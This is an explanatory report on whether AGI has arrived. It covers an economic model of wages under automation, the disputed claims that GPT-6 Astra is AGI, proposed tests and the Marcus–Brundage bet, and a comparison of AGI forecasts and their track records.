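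Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price will rise without limit. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are likely examples. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality and crafts, can stay at the same level without holding back growth. As computing power grows, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside machines. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because computing power is worth more elsewhere.

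If all work is bottleneck work, output eventually becomes

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit. Workers together earn *A* × *H*, so their share of income is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*). Suppose *H* is 100. When *Q* is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When *Q* reaches 9,900, output is 50 times as large and workers receive 1% of it, so their total pay is the same as before.

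A worker's wage can't stay above the cost of the computing that would replace them. If a computer can do a bookkeeper's job for $30 an hour, an employer won't pay the bookkeeper $40. The same limit applies to people who do supplementary work, so that work can keep them employed, but their wages can't keep rising forever.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The argument assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land or energy, the people in the zone could be worse off than before. Individual workers can also lose, because a rare skill stops earning a premium once AI can do the last task that requires it. These losses come suddenly if better methods make automation possible, and more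 gradually if the methods already exist but there isn't enough computing power.

Restrepo's rough figures suggest that computing power could limit AGI's economic effect at first. He estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain 10¹⁵ or more. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 8,000 times the computers' capacity. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, workers would still receive nearly all income on the day AGI arrived. The world has added many computers since that estimate, and doing a job may take far less computing than a whole brain does, so any delay from limited computing power could be much shorter.

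### What economic data can reveal

Economic data can rule out the claim that AI already does most of the work people did a few years ago. If AI had taken over half of that work, output per hour would have roughly doubled, whether the people it replaced had moved to other work or become unemployed. Productivity growing at 2.1% a year takes about 33 years to double.

The same data can't show whether AI is able to do most of the work, which is the test in the Charter's definition. A capable system could have little effect for a time because people check its work slowly, companies haven't reorganized, or there isn't enough computing power to run it widely.

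A productivity boom wouldn't settle the question either. US productivity grew at nearly 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, largely because of ordinary computers and software. If the latest quarter's 3.6% growth continued for several years, it would be good evidence of an important technology, but that technology might still need people for most of the work. Workers' share of income could also fall for other reasons, such as companies gaining more power to raise prices.

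More detailed data would help explain why AI has changed the economy so little so far. Companies could record how often they accept an agent's work without changes and how long they spend checking it. Statisticians could track starting pay and hiring in the occupations that GDPval covers. If AI passed tests of an occupation's work and cost less than people, but pay and hiring in that occupation stayed the same for years, even at new companies built around AI, the tests would probably be missing something important about the job.

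## Has AGI arrived, and if not, when is it expected?

Productivity figures show that in September 2026 AI wasn't yet doing most paid work. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless said that AGI had arrived, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed three days later. Most people who have published dates still put AGI in the future, anywhere from 2027 to the next century. Their dates vary so widely partly because they are forecasting different things.

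### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman hedged more than the headlines suggested. When reporters asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model," Fried reported. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there" while leaving readers to decide. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

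In an interview recorded before the launch, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI (卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*). This prediction is about people's opinions and would be hard to prove wrong. He also said that companies would still need to supervise and track what such systems do.

Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", in a post that also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips used to train Astra and another 400,000 on the way. Eleven days earlier, according to Duprey (2026) in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, he had told investors that AI had reached AGI "for many tasks" but that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He thought it mattered more that AI was doing useful work at a profit. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes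 that he had already announced AGI in March, citing the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw.

Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make it false. The bigger problem is that neither named a test for Astra to pass, so nobody can check the claim.

Other experts disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it arrived with language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than today's models. Constantin reported that Shane Legg of Google DeepMind told the Financial Times it was too early to declare AGI. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, said Astra only did things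 he could do himself, but faster. That counts against Astra if AGI requires creativity, but much less under the economic definition, since employers often pay for speed.

### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the past 75 years. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. The proposals include the Turing test and Nilsson's employment test, along with:

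- the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain
- Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home
- the robot student test, in which a robot has to earn a university degree

For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra can't take the coffee test without a robot. In published results, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. None of these tests has a score at which a system becomes AGI.

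The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with other models' work. OpenAI announced its proof of the Navier–Stokes result within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra helped formalize and verify it. The distinction matters more for the claim that Astra is AGI than for the claim that OpenAI has reached AGI, because the Charter refers to "systems" in the plural.

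### Ten tasks and a bet

One proposed test has a pass mark of eight tasks out of ten. In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to pass it by the end of 2027. Both agreed that a pass would be strong evidence that AI had become general. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they describe three levels of difficulty.

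| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write accurate, engaging obituaries and short biographies; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

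The AI can't be ten unrelated systems, and each task is limited to around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide.

Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 if Marcus wins. At those odds, Brundage's side is a fair bet only if AI has about a 91% chance of succeeding (20 ÷ 22). In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. They also gave AI a 99% chance of understanding novels and a 90% chance of converting proofs before 2030, so they did expect AI to do some of the tasks eventually.

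The pass mark of eight is high, because a system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score only six. It would need two more tasks from the last row. Converting proofs looks the most likely, given Astra's work on Navier–Stokes. For the other, the judges would have to accept a book, a screenplay or a discovery as equal to the best that people produce.

On the day Astra launched, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof just afterward, and the judges might now have to consider whether it counts as a Nobel-caliber discovery.

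The bet is a poor test of whether AI meets the economic definition. It excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in hardware. A system could also do most of the world's bookkeeping, programming and customer service but fail to meet the bet's terms because its novels weren't good enough.

### The claims under the economic definition

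The best case for Brockman and Huang starts with the Charter's definition of AGI, which depends on what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone employs them to do it. Astra can operate ordinary office software without a special connection, so in principle it can attempt almost any work done on a screen. Earlier models had already done well on GDPval's office tasks. If we count tasks instead of whole jobs, a system that could do all screen work might reach the Charter's threshold without robots.

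But Astra couldn't do all screen work, where the case for AGI should be strongest. It failed at about four-fifths of the projects on the Remote Labor Index and fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The share of work it can do is even lower when physical work is included. The Charter also requires "highly autonomous" systems, and Brockman expected companies to keep supervising them.

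In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) considered several definitions of AGI the day after the launch and settled on "proto-AGI". He thought the public evidence showed a major advance, but not superiority at most economically valuable work. His assessment seems right as of September 2026. To argue that AGI has arrived, someone would have to count tasks instead of jobs, give physical work little weight, treat supervised work as autonomous, and still explain why Astra failed at most of the freelance projects.

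### Current forecasts

In October 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"*. By AGI he means a system that has the full range of human cognitive abilities and performs consistently. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in about 1910 and see whether it could develop general relativity.

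Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI". In November he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. In the debate Patel hosted that month, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that Sam Altman called AGI "very close" in July. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's older forecast of "powerful AI", which the company has compared to a country of geniuses in a data center.

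The largest survey of AI researchers is even older. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 of them in October 2023, before the first reasoning models were released, so the dates respondents gave are probably too late.

| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen | Estimate | Must it do physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI exceeds the most capable people and works alone for up to weeks | Early 2027 | No |
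| Altman | July 2026 | AGI, with no definition given | "Very close" | Not stated |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 | No |
| Legg | November 2026 | AI does the cognitive tasks most people can | 65% before 2028 | No |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | No |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | No |
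| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Yes |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Yes |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 | Yes |

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Legg's and Erdil's headline dates are about 12 years apart but compatible, because minimal AGI needs no robots or expert skills, while full automation needs both. If AI mastered screen work in 2030, factories might still need about five years to build enough robots for half of the world's physical work. Full automation would come later still, which fits a date of about 2040. Altman also separates screen work from physical work. He called AGI very close but expected robots to take another two to three years to reach their "ChatGPT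 moment", when many people start using them.

The wording of the survey's questions affected researchers' estimates even though both questions included physical work. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks, yet the estimates for the two were 69 years apart. People may think of short, separate activities when they read "task" and of a surgeon's or carpenter's whole job when they read "occupation". A single date from such a survey means little without the exact question.

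Forecasters still disagree when they use the same definition. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Both forecasts are about software that exceeds people at cognitive work, so the difference isn't due to robotics. They disagree about how quickly AI can speed up its own development.

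### Extending a trend

Many forecasts extend a trend. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a longer task is

time = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

Suppose the best agent has a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks. The table shows how long it would take for that horizon to reach a month of human work (167 hours) or a year (2,000 hours).

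| Target | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| One year of work | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |

The choice of target affects the forecast even more than the choice of trend, and the formula doesn't determine which target counts as AGI. The weakest assumption is that progress on the measured tasks carries over to other work, since an agent that can do a year of programming may still be unable to run a clinic's front desk.

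Forecasters can also adjust a whole scenario's dates to match the pace of progress so far. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75%, which would move the mid-2029 date up to about the end of 2028.

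This method assumes that the pace stays the same. Leaving aside any help from AI with the research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to fall as computing power and research staff grew more slowly. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests the pace may rise instead.

### Modeling the economy

Economic models start from investment and computing power instead of test scores. In GATE, a model that Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, companies invest in computing, which automates more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment. Unlike a trend in test scores, a model like this can include the cost of chips and the way unautomated tasks limit total output.

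The weak point of forecasts based on computing power is the link between computing power and automation. Suppose effective computing, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold each year. Automating all work would then take four years if it requires 10,000 times as much effective computing as today, and nine years if it requires a billion times as much. Nobody has measured the requirement, so forecasters have to choose a figure, and their choice largely determines the date they predict.

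### How well have forecasters done?

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

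The forecasts missed most clearly on revenue and benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 would be 32%, but models had reached 94% by September.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress, which was only 65% to 75% of what it predicted. This doesn't contradict Todd, because the scenario predicted much faster progress than most forecasts did.

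Some optimists were early rather than wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about eight months after the deadline.

Recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious, but some earlier ones were too optimistic. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). That is a stricter standard than the economic definition of AGI, and Simon's deadline passed 41 years ago. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took 39. The archive collects only failed predictions, so it can't show how often forecasters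 are too optimistic.

### From benchmarks and revenue to jobs

General automation may not come sooner than forecasters expect, even though Todd's results suggest it might, because some predictions about work have expected change too early rather than too late. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions. The one that came true was about a test, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four that failed were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are too few to establish a pattern, and the site deliberately picks the loudest ones.

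FrontierMath is also close to the best case for AI, because a program can check the answers. A forecaster who greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may still be about right on when AI will be able to manage a hotel.

Revenue is better evidence because customers pay for what they find useful. But US employers pay more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries. AI revenue of $100 billion is less than 1% of that, and much of it comes from other countries or from people using chatbots at home. Revenue can understate AI's effect, since AI may cost much less than the labor it replaces. But even if every dollar spent on AI replaced ten dollars of wages, $100 billion would replace $1 trillion, or about 8% of the US total. So superforecasters could be badly wrong about revenue and still not be far off on the share of work that AI does.

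Todd's results are a good reason to move forecasts earlier for when AI will be able to do most screen work, especially tasks with checkable answers. They are much weaker evidence about when employers will actually hand over that work, because the failed predictions about this were too early. They offer almost no guidance on physical work, since mathematics scores and a software company's revenue don't indicate how soon a robot will be able to repair a boiler.
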